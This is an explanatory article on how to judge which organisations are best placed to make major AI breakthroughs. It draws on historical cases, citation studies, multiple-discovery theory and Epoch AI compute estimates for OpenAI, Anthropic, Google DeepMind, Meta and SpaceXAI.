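# Which organisations are best placed to make major AI breakthroughs, and how to judge that position

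## What is a major AI breakthrough, and who might make one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as translating a text, writing software or proving a theorem. For most of its history, universities and a few industrial laboratories did the research. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, now train the most capable systems, while universities, start-ups and state laboratories still contribute methods. Occasionally, one of these organisations makes an advance big enough that the others change what they are working on. The question of which is best placed to make the next one is hard to state precisely, because people use both "breakthrough" and "first" to mean several different things.

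### How developers build and measure a model

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it does this depends on numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The whole computation that produces a model is called a training run.

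The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two main stages in training the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. In pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, which needs less computation and a good deal of human labour. One important post-training technique is reinforcement learning, in which the training algorithm rewards the outputs that developers want and penalises the others. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer, the reward can be based on that check. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Since January 2025, improvements have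 come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them, and less from making models larger.

Compute is the computing power that an organisation has for research, training and running models. Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, explains the calculation in its dataset *AI Chip Users* (2026). It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a fast but imprecise format, by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

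A rough calculation connects the two units. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so 100,000 of them running for 90 days at an assumed 40% of their peak would perform about 6 × 10²⁶. The actual total depends on how well an organisation uses its chips, which H100-equivalents leave out because they measure only peak performance.

Developers also differ in how much access they give others to their models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but many companies keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface. An internal model is one that a lab uses but has not released. In September 2026, OpenAI had an internal model that it described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its released model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Outsiders know little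 about how companies develop, test and use such models.

### Inventing, scaling up, and results made with AI

A breakthrough is an advance in AI methods or abilities that changes what others in the field build or what AI systems can do. It can be a new idea or a new system, but writers often mean only one of these. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the expert survey, fundamental conceptual breakthroughs are rare and hard to predict. Google DeepMind researchers, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), count many "capability breakthroughs" over the last 10 to 15 years and credit them largely to more computation and data. Both can be right, because the first claim is about ideas and the second is about what finished systems can do. But a reader who assumes that both texts use the word in the same sense will misjudge how often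 breakthroughs happen and what it takes to make one.

Inventing a method means finding a new way to build or train a model. The standard example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most leading models still use.

Scaling up turns known methods into a much more capable system. The clearest example is GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. The year before, several researchers who would later found Anthropic had worked out scaling laws, regular relationships that let them predict how much a model improves as it grows and trains on more data. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it was partly because of these laws that the same team led the effort to train GPT-3, which had more than 173 billion parameters. Its design was close to that of a much smaller predecessor, but it had new capabilities, and other companies began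 building large models of their own.

A scientific result obtained by using AI is something else again. In October 2026 an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, found an algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, that runs faster than a long-standing conjecture allowed. The model produced 14 million tokens (fragments of words) on the way to the core of it and had no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). This is an important result in computer science, and strong evidence that Anthropic had a very capable model. It did not in itself change how anyone builds AI. The breakthrough, if there was one, lay in the model and the methods behind it. (The line blurs once models do AI research. If Claude found a better way to train its successor, that would be a result made with AI and a new method at once.)

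A new method can be scaled up years after it was invented, and by a different organisation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an analysis of language-model pretraining, gives one reason, which is that some improvements look modest in small experiments and show their value only in large training runs. A group with few chips may therefore be unable to tell that it has invented something important. A new method also has to suit existing chips and software before anyone can use it at scale, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says this "could take many years".

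Organisations with less money can still invent new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, catalogues methods used in leading open models. Some took a great many computing operations to develop, for instance because the work involved training large models. Others took very few in total, though they could still require a lot of hardware at once.

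How large an advance must be to count as major is a matter of judgement that no measure settles. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a 2019 Stanford workshop where participants asked whether numbers alone could separate papers with new ideas from papers that extend old ones. One speaker presented a method for measuring how much a publication contributes to progress on a task. But participants agreed that marginal improvements are often important contributions, and many warned that a better score on one test may reflect overfitting, where a system adapts to the test without getting much better at the task. The definition above is also limited, because an observer can check only afterwards whether others changed what they build.

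### First to do what, and by when?

Calling an organisation "best placed" is a forecast, which needs a recognisable event, a time period and a definition of "first". An organisation can be first to invent a method, to scale it up into a much more capable system, or to release that system to the public.

Who gets credit for large language models depends on whether one counts invention, scaling or release. Google invented their basic design, and OpenAI first scaled it up to the size of GPT-3. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but decided to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. An observer who went by release dates would have credited OpenAI with a chatbot and Anthropic with nothing, although Anthropic had had a model for months. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and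 the best public systems had narrowed.

Of the three, release is by far the easiest to observe. Invention can stay hidden because a company need not publish what it finds. Anthropic, for example, wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. Scaling up can also stay hidden as long as the resulting model remains internal. People are therefore tempted to answer the question about release when they have asked about invention or scaling up.

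The time window matters as much. A forecast made in 2018 and running to 2026 would have had to leave room for Anthropic, which was not founded until 2021, whereas one running to 2020 would not. Short windows favour organisations that already have the people and chips, while long ones leave time for newcomers, changes of ownership and new ideas. Recognition also takes time. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, notes that after Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, about ten years passed before there was a compelling demonstration and a major funder took notice. A forecast that named the right laboratory would still have looked wrong after two years.

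"Who will make the next AI breakthrough?" is too vague to answer. A more specific question is "Which organisation will be first to release, before the end of 2028, a model that can learn an unfamiliar office job from a month of practice?", which can be answered if there is an agreed test. If the question were instead who will first publish the key method for such a model, a university group would become a serious possibility. The possible answers must include "nobody" and a near-tie. For example, OpenAI independently reported a result similar to Claude's on 3-SAT at about the same time. Historians of science call this multiple discovery, and the first group may be ahead by only days.

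### The question as a research problem

Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, set much of this out as a research agenda in 2018. As a starting point, section 2.1 lists compute, talent, data, insight and money as plausible inputs to AI progress, but gives no evidence on how much each one counts. Dafoe calls for usable measures of all five, with separate figures for each organisation and country that matters, including how fast its inputs and abilities are changing. Dafoe singles out China as poorly understood, and elsewhere adds an organisation's legal structure, goals and way of selecting leaders.

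Section 2.2 of the agenda covers the link between inputs and outcomes, which Dafoe calls the "AI production function". The questions are how breakthroughs depend on inputs, how quickly an organisation can buy what it lacks, and how easy it is to enter the field or to leapfrog, which means to pass the leaders without first matching them step by step. The value of a ranking by resources depends on the answers. If breakthroughs follow inputs closely and money buys inputs quickly, a rich latecomer can catch up, and today's order is a poor guide to the order in five years. If the inputs take a long time to build up, the leaders should keep their places. If breakthroughs depend only loosely on inputs, a count of chips and staff is a weak guide. Dafoe also asks researchers to write down explicit models whose predictions others can check, instead of relying on experts' occasional guesses.

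Measurement has advanced further than modelling. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* included data on revenue, funding, staff and compute, as well as a daily archive of job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the compute figures are estimates, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI often infers compute from spending and electrical capacity, and its ranges are especially uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta. Insight has no obvious unit of measurement. Speakers at the Stanford workshop had earlier made a similar complaint about skills and management practices, which change quickly and often have no market price.

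### Who needs an answer

Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists worried about extreme risks, and asked them to prepare for a scenario in which a leading lab concludes that a big push over 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations or persuasion. A government would need some idea beforehand of which labs to talk to and whose security to worry about. For that purpose, "first" should mean the first lab to have such a system internally, since someone could steal or misuse it before release, whereas a consumer protection agency can wait until the product is out.

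Officials who hope to slow or steer AI by controlling chips need to know whether groups with few chips can produce important methods. For people deciding where to work, the best choice depends on what they want to do there. Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that serious safety research needs access to the most capable models, and someone who accepts this has a reason to join a leading lab. A philanthropist who thinks the next important method is still missing might do better to fund a university group. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later review of the research literature, treats the question of which actors will first deploy advanced AI as a separate topic. Of the three senses of "breakthrough", deployment is closest to release, so knowing who will deploy first would not settle who will invent the methods.

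### The candidates

Epoch AI judges that five American developers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch adds that it knows the American industry better than those of other countries. A list of organisations that might make a breakthrough has to be wider, because some could invent a method without being able to scale it up.

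A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit business, as OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that the foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27% after the company's 2025 restructuring. SpaceX, the rocket company, has acquired xAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In the table, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI well beyond that.

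| Candidate | Type | Owner or funder | Main stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company under a non-profit foundation | The foundation, Microsoft and other investors | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Investors, including Amazon and Google | Safety research on the most capable models |
| Google DeepMind | Lab inside a company | Alphabet, Google's parent | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity |
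| Meta | Company with its own AI labs | Public shareholders | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| SpaceXAI | Lab inside a company | SpaceX | Understand the universe (xAI's founding aim) |
| Microsoft | Company with its own AI lab | Public shareholders | "Humanist superintelligence", under human control |
| Main Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai | Technology groups and younger AI companies | Parent companies, founders and investors | Varies; Alibaba and DeepSeek both name AGI |
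| New research companies, such as Safe Superintelligence | Start-ups | Mostly venture investors | Usually one research bet; here, safe superintelligence |
| Universities | Public or non-profit institutions | Governments, donors, fees, companies | Teaching and published research |
| States and their militaries | Public bodies | Taxpayers | National security and economic strength |

Companies write their mission statements for the public, so the last column is a poor guide to what they will do. The organisations in the table are also connected. Microsoft competes with OpenAI and owns part of it. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and Google DeepMind cannot use many of Google's chips because other customers and other parts of Google are using them.

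## Where did past AI breakthroughs come from?

Seven advances since 2012 stand out for how much they changed what AI developers build. In most cases, the organisation that gained most had taken the central idea from elsewhere. The table gives the number of authors on the paper that introduced each advance, a rough guide to the size of the team. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip most developers use to train models.

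| Advance | Made by | Authors | Compute | Where the main ideas came from | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an image classifier (2012) | University of Toronto | 3 | 2 gaming GPUs for under a week | Work on neural networks since the 1980s | Google and other technology companies |
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program (2016) | DeepMind | 20 | 50 GPUs for about a month | University research on search and reinforcement learning | DeepMind |
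| Transformer (2017) | Google | 8 | 8 GPUs; 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | "Attention", from the University of Montreal | OpenAI, then all leading labs |
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 31 | About 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Google's transformer | OpenAI |
| Training from human feedback (2017; applied to GPT-3 in 2022) | OpenAI with DeepMind, then OpenAI | 6, then 20 | In 2022, under 2% of GPT-3's | University work on learning from human ratings | OpenAI, through ChatGPT |
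| o1, a reasoning model (2024) | OpenAI | Over 200 | Undisclosed | Step-by-step prompting, from Google | OpenAI, then its rivals |
| DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model (2025) | DeepSeek | About 200 | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all for the base model | The example of o1, and DeepSeek's own methods | DeepSeek, and developers who lacked a reasoning model |

### Inventors and exploiters

AlexNet came from three researchers at the University of Toronto: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. They entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Neural networks of this kind were decades old, and a Swiss group had already won smaller image contests by training them on GPUs. The Toronto group trained a bigger one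 on far more data. Google bought the three researchers' start-up a few months later.

AlphaGo is the exception to the pattern. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, combined known search and reinforcement learning methods in a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and then developed the approach further itself. Few universities could have paid for that work. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) cites an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, the program's successor. By comparison, Carnegie Mellon University's robotics lab, the largest in the world, had a yearly budget of $90 million.

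Training from human feedback began as a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2017, six of their researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. They trained a neural network to predict the answers, and used its predictions as the reward when training the robot by reinforcement learning. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip. Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT within the year. DeepMind had no comparable product, although it had helped to invent the method and had large language models of its own.

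A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Google researchers showed in early 2022 that a large model did better on hard problems if the prompt included worked examples with the steps written out. OpenAI went further with o1, using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason well, but kept most of the details to itself. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose researchers had mostly trained in China, published a comparable model, R1, and described how it was trained, making public a method that only a few companies had understood. The method was fairly simple and consisted mainly of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek put the cost of this stage at about $294,000, on top of nearly $6 million for the final training run of the base model.

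All seven cases are famous because they worked, so they show only where successful ideas came from. A forecaster also needs to know how often a rich lab scaled up an idea and got nothing for it, which these cases cannot show.

### The transformer, from Google to OpenAI

Before 2017, most translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Training was slow because the calculation for each word had to wait for the previous one. In 2014, researchers in Montreal added a mechanism called attention. As the network produces each word of the translation, attention weights every word of the original by its relevance.

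Eight researchers at Google created the transformer by removing the recurrence from earlier networks and keeping the attention. At each layer, a transformer updates its representation of every word by mixing in information from the other words, in proportions that depend on what it learned in training. A GPU can do this for all the words of a training text at once, so developers could train much larger networks on much more text. The experiments were small, and plenty of university groups had the hardware to run them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that they took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

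OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model in June 2018. Even the variant it chose, which predicts text from left to right, had appeared in a Google paper that January. OpenAI's contribution was to keep making the model bigger. The first GPT had 117 million parameters, and a year later GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Training GPT-3 took nearly 8,000 times as much computation as all the experiments in the transformer paper.

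Google used its own invention, the transformer, in BERT, a model that fills gaps in a text. It published BERT in October 2018 and soon used it to interpret search queries. But a model that fills gaps is a poor basis for a chatbot, and Google was wary of releasing the chatbots it did build. Someone who predicted in 2016 that Google would invent the next important network design would have been right, but would probably have been wrong to expect Google to be first to turn it into a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

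Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of compute. It attributes this partly to such companies' ability to pay for the best researchers. The transformer fits this explanation well, but not the simpler theory that having more compute leads directly to breakthroughs, because Google needed very little of its compute to invent it.

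### Counting each company's innovations

A handful of famous cases may mislead, so some researchers have tried to count contributions across the whole industry. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared 23 companies using 66,175 publications from 2010 to June 2023. It counted the citations each paper received in its year of publication and the three years after, to limit the advantage of older papers.

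Google and Microsoft had the most publications and citations in total. Citations per author gave a different order, with OpenAI receiving about 96 a year, DeepMind 47, the Chinese company SenseTime 37 and Microsoft 26. Huawei and Tencent published many papers, but most Chinese companies had far fewer citations per author than the American leaders. Cottier and colleagues warn that much Chinese research appears outside the journals and conferences they covered.

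They also compared the largest training runs that companies had announced. Google's largest run grew about 10-million-fold in 11 years, while OpenAI's and Meta's each grew about a million-fold in six. Notable AI systems averaged about 4,000-fold growth over six years. By mid-2023 the largest run was OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's PaLM 2 was at 7 × 10²⁴ and Anthropic's Claude 2 at 4 × 10²⁴, although Anthropic was only two years old.

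Cottier and colleagues traced who invented the methods inside large language models. They took a list of methods from a survey of the field, found the earliest paper on each, and checked which of them the ten largest publicly documented models used. Twenty-six methods had authors at a company. The ten models used Google's methods 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. Google's total leaves out DeepMind, which was then a separate lab. Developers adopted OpenAI's innovations about a third as often as Google's in the year that OpenAI held the record for the largest training run.

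These counts have weaknesses, several of them noted in the study. Removing one debatable entry, the use of prompts with examples in them, would put Meta ahead of OpenAI. The totals leave out methods that came only from universities, such as Adam, a very widely used training algorithm. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are missing because too little was public about them, so the ten models include four from Google or DeepMind, two from Meta and none from OpenAI. The choice of models matters because developers tend to use their own methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, five of which DeepSeek had developed. Google's lead is probably too large for such choices to reverse, but they could easily change the order of the organisations behind it.

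That later catalogue, the closest thing to an update, covers 36 pretraining methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. It labels 29 as industry work and seven as academic. The academic ones include FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, and a widely used variant of the Adam optimiser. The catalogue covers only open-weight models, so it leaves out methods that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret.

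*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) divides models' performance between scale, methods shared across the field, and techniques private to one company. Scale mattered most at the frontier, while elsewhere shared and private methods substantially reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability. This kind of analysis can show that a company has an advantage beyond scale, but it cannot identify who invented what.

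### What publications and citations miss

Some of the problems are clerical. The database that Cottier and colleagues used credited a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, with 18,199 citations, to OpenAI because Sutskever worked there by then. Its entry for the GPT-3 paper did not list OpenAI. The researchers removed the reprint and added 82 OpenAI publications by hand, about half of the company's final total. Another database showed 1.9 times as many citations on average, and 4.2 times as many for OpenAI.

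Even careful work that fixes errors like these will miss papers that nobody published. Technology companies used to attract academics by promising they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that after ChatGPT, the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing. At DeepMind, researchers must now wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and often have to persuade several colleagues first. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one of them said in a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Fortune (2026) adds that work exposing weaknesses in products became particularly hard to publish.

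Citation counts were a reasonable guide to who was inventing things in 2017, but they are a poor guide for the leading labs in 2026, because a lab that stops publishing looks the same in the citation data as one that has stopped having ideas. Companies on their own produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, but some of those were collaborations with universities. Over the same period, companies' share of important new models went up.

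### Companies and universities

Companies' share of AI research began to rise soon after AlexNet. Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet result as a shock that most researchers had not expected, and used conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened without it. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than that estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute these differences partly to unequal access to compute.

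The latest figures from Stanford HAI show a much starker division, but only for finished models:

| Measure | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 (95 in total) | 87 | 1 |
| AI publications, 2024 (where the affiliation is known) | 11.5% | 68.1% |

Companies and universities built another five of the models together. Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand for advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or being highly cited. A university that invents a training method gets no credit on this list when a company uses the method in a model. The classification also favours companies slightly. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a system as joint work only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side.

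A simple count of papers gives a minor paper the same weight as the one that introduced the transformer. Counting citations partly corrects for this. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found that papers with a company author received significantly more citations than academic ones. They also received more attention online, so fame may explain part of the difference. An earlier study by Hartmann and Henkel, which Färber and Tampakis review, found that academic and corporate papers from 2004 to 2016 were about equal in quality.

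Companies' presence in the AI literature has shrunk a little since about 2020. The share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020 and has since fallen by about a seventh, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). Google led language model research in the early years, but *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that universities such as Tsinghua had overtaken companies by 2024. It attributes this to academics catching up with help from open models. Growing secrecy at the companies would produce the same pattern, and publication data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

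Universities therefore deserve more weight than their share of models (one in 95) in predicting who will invent the next important method, but much less than their share of publications (68%) in predicting who will scale it up.

### Multiple discovery

The near-simultaneous 3-SAT results of 2026 are an example of multiple discovery, which sociologists have studied for about a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that once the necessary knowledge exists, someone is almost bound to make the discovery. Robert Merton developed the idea in 1961 and suggested that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

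If an advance is "in the air" in this sense, being first to make it is weak evidence that an organisation was better placed than others, because someone else would soon have made it.

The historian Derek de Solla Price offered a less deterministic reading. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. By chance alone, about 368 apples will be grabbed by one person, 184 by two and 61 by three, which is close to the proportions Merton found. Another 368 will be grabbed by nobody. So a long list of multiple discoveries does not prove that every discovery was inevitable, and some good ideas may go undiscovered for years. In this model, about 42% of the apples found have more than one finder. With three times as many people the figure is 84%, so multiple discovery should become more common as more labs work on the same problems.

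In December 2014, two groups released papers less than two weeks apart on neural networks that predicted expert Go moves. One group was in Edinburgh, and the other included researchers at Toronto, Google and DeepMind. Facebook was building a similar program in 2015. Several groups had the idea, but only DeepMind turned it into a program that could beat a champion.

Facebook and Google researchers both developed translation systems without recurrence, but they used different mechanisms. Facebook's team published its system in May 2017, a month before Google's transformer paper, but developers of large language models did not adopt Facebook's design. Without Google's team, the field might have spent some years on a worse design. Baidu researchers also reported regular relationships between data, model size and performance in 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's better-known paper on scaling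 laws, but OpenAI was the company that acted on them.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day in January 2025 that DeepSeek released R1. The two teams had arrived at similar training methods, probably independently of each other. But both built on OpenAI's work. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that reinforcement learning could produce such a model, and knowing that something works saves a lot of searching.

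When judging a lab's position from a past "first", it helps to know how far behind the next group was and whether that group had the leader's example to follow. DeepSeek was about four months behind OpenAI's o1 and had that example. So o1 is good evidence that OpenAI could find a new direction before others, but much weaker evidence that it could keep the advantage.

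## How much does computing power decide?

How much compute matters depends on the kind of advance. Google invented the transformer with very little compute, but OpenAI needed a great deal to turn it into GPT-3.

The most familiar use of computing power is a larger training run, which can give a model abilities that smaller versions lack. Labs also need compute for experiments. Most ideas for improving a model fail, and labs usually test them by training one model with the change and another without it, then comparing the two. A lab with more chips can test more ideas at once, on models closer in size to the one it plans to release. More recently, models have begun to do part of the research themselves, and every copy needs chips to run on. In one week of July 2026, this work took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety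 Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Companies also use many of their chips for work other than research, such as answering customers' questions, so a company's total can be a poor guide to how much computing power its researchers have.

### Owned, rented and left over for research

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of them, more than any other company. But Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and runs Google's own models for business customers. Google DeepMind shares the rest with internal services such as recommendation systems. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and in mid-2025 it used roughly half of its compute to choose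 the posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI and Anthropic would rank near the bottom by ownership because they rent almost all of their compute.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each lab actually used, for all purposes, in December 2025:

| Lab | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for electrical power |
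| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Guesses about its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Spending, a rival's memo, one large data centre |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Guesses about its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Two well-documented data centres |

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half for serving customers. Anthropic's split was different, at least in the first half of 2026, when most of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and development and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

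The share of compute each company uses for research could matter more than its total. If Anthropic was already using two-thirds of its compute for research in December 2025, it would have had about 790,000 H100-equivalents for research, against about 870,000 at OpenAI. OpenAI's lead would then be about 10%, compared with 46% in total compute. This calculation combines figures from two periods and treats shares of spending as shares of chips, so it shows only how easily the gap could narrow.

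### How power, spending and chips become an estimate

OpenAI is the only leading lab that has published its compute in terms of electrical power. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and servers and assumptions about which generations of chip OpenAI had. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the power used per H100-equivalent fell from 1.9 kilowatts in 2023 to 1.1 in 2025, and a ninefold rise in power became a 17-fold rise in compute. A wrong assumption about the mix of chips would therefore make the estimate inaccurate.

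OpenAI's spending can be used to check estimates of its computing stock. The press reported that it paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would rent an average of about 900,000 over the year, which is plausible for a stock that grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million.

The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, over 70% of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year. There is also physical evidence from a campus in Indiana, where Amazon had installed chips for Anthropic equivalent to about 500,000 H100s.

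Epoch AI combines such clues using Monte Carlo models. A computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity, such as the share of Google's chips that DeepMind gets, works out the total, and repeats this many times. The 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the results. Epoch AI says some inputs are guesswork, so the intervals describe its own uncertainty rather than measurement error in the usual sense.

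The intervals for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute mostly overlap, mainly because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, DeepMind had about a 40% chance of having more compute than OpenAI, so the claim that OpenAI had the most is weakly supported. Epoch AI is much more confident that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, although those intervals overlap too.

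The figures exclude chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including them would add roughly 25% to each lab's total, but the labs do not control these chips and could not switch them to research.

### What changed in 2026

The December 2025 ranking may already be out of date. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the previous year's total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, and up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic would spend almost $40 billion a year, which is no longer far behind OpenAI's plan. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at 3x per year.

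However, spending overstates the gain in computing power. Anthropic's third-quarter costs include $5 billion of short-term commitments, priced well above similar compute under multi-year agreements, according to the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). A lab that pays this much extra must be very short of chips.

Some of the new supply came from a competitor. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own models, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If nothing else had changed since December, the deal would have raised Anthropic's total to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and cut SpaceXAI's to about 0.3 million. But much else did change, including a large expansion of the second Memphis site. Google also rents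 capacity from SpaceX.

A lab can therefore gain or lose a large part of its compute in a few months. Ranking labs by the data centres their owners build would have left out this deal. Renting from a rival is also risky, since the rival may want its chips back.

### What do inventions cost?

Many important pretraining methods needed relatively little compute to develop, which suggests that compute is not the main limit on invention. Peter Barnett added up the computation in the experiments that the original papers reported for the 36 methods catalogued in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. About half needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation in total because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be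 shown to work without training a model. One of these nine, ZeRO, which splits a model across many chips, still needed a large cluster for testing.

Among methods that needed more than a negligible amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trends continue to 2028, the median method will take about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Renting that hardware for a year, at $2 an hour per H100, would cost about $17.5 million. Most university groups could not afford this, but a well-funded start-up could. SpaceXAI had about 600 times as much computing power as that at the end of 2025.

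Barnett gives several reasons these figures may be too low. They leave out all of post-training, much of the later work that showed a method held up in large models, and failed experiments, which authors rarely report. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, so some of the methods may have been possible with less computing power.

### Are the largest training runs still necessary?

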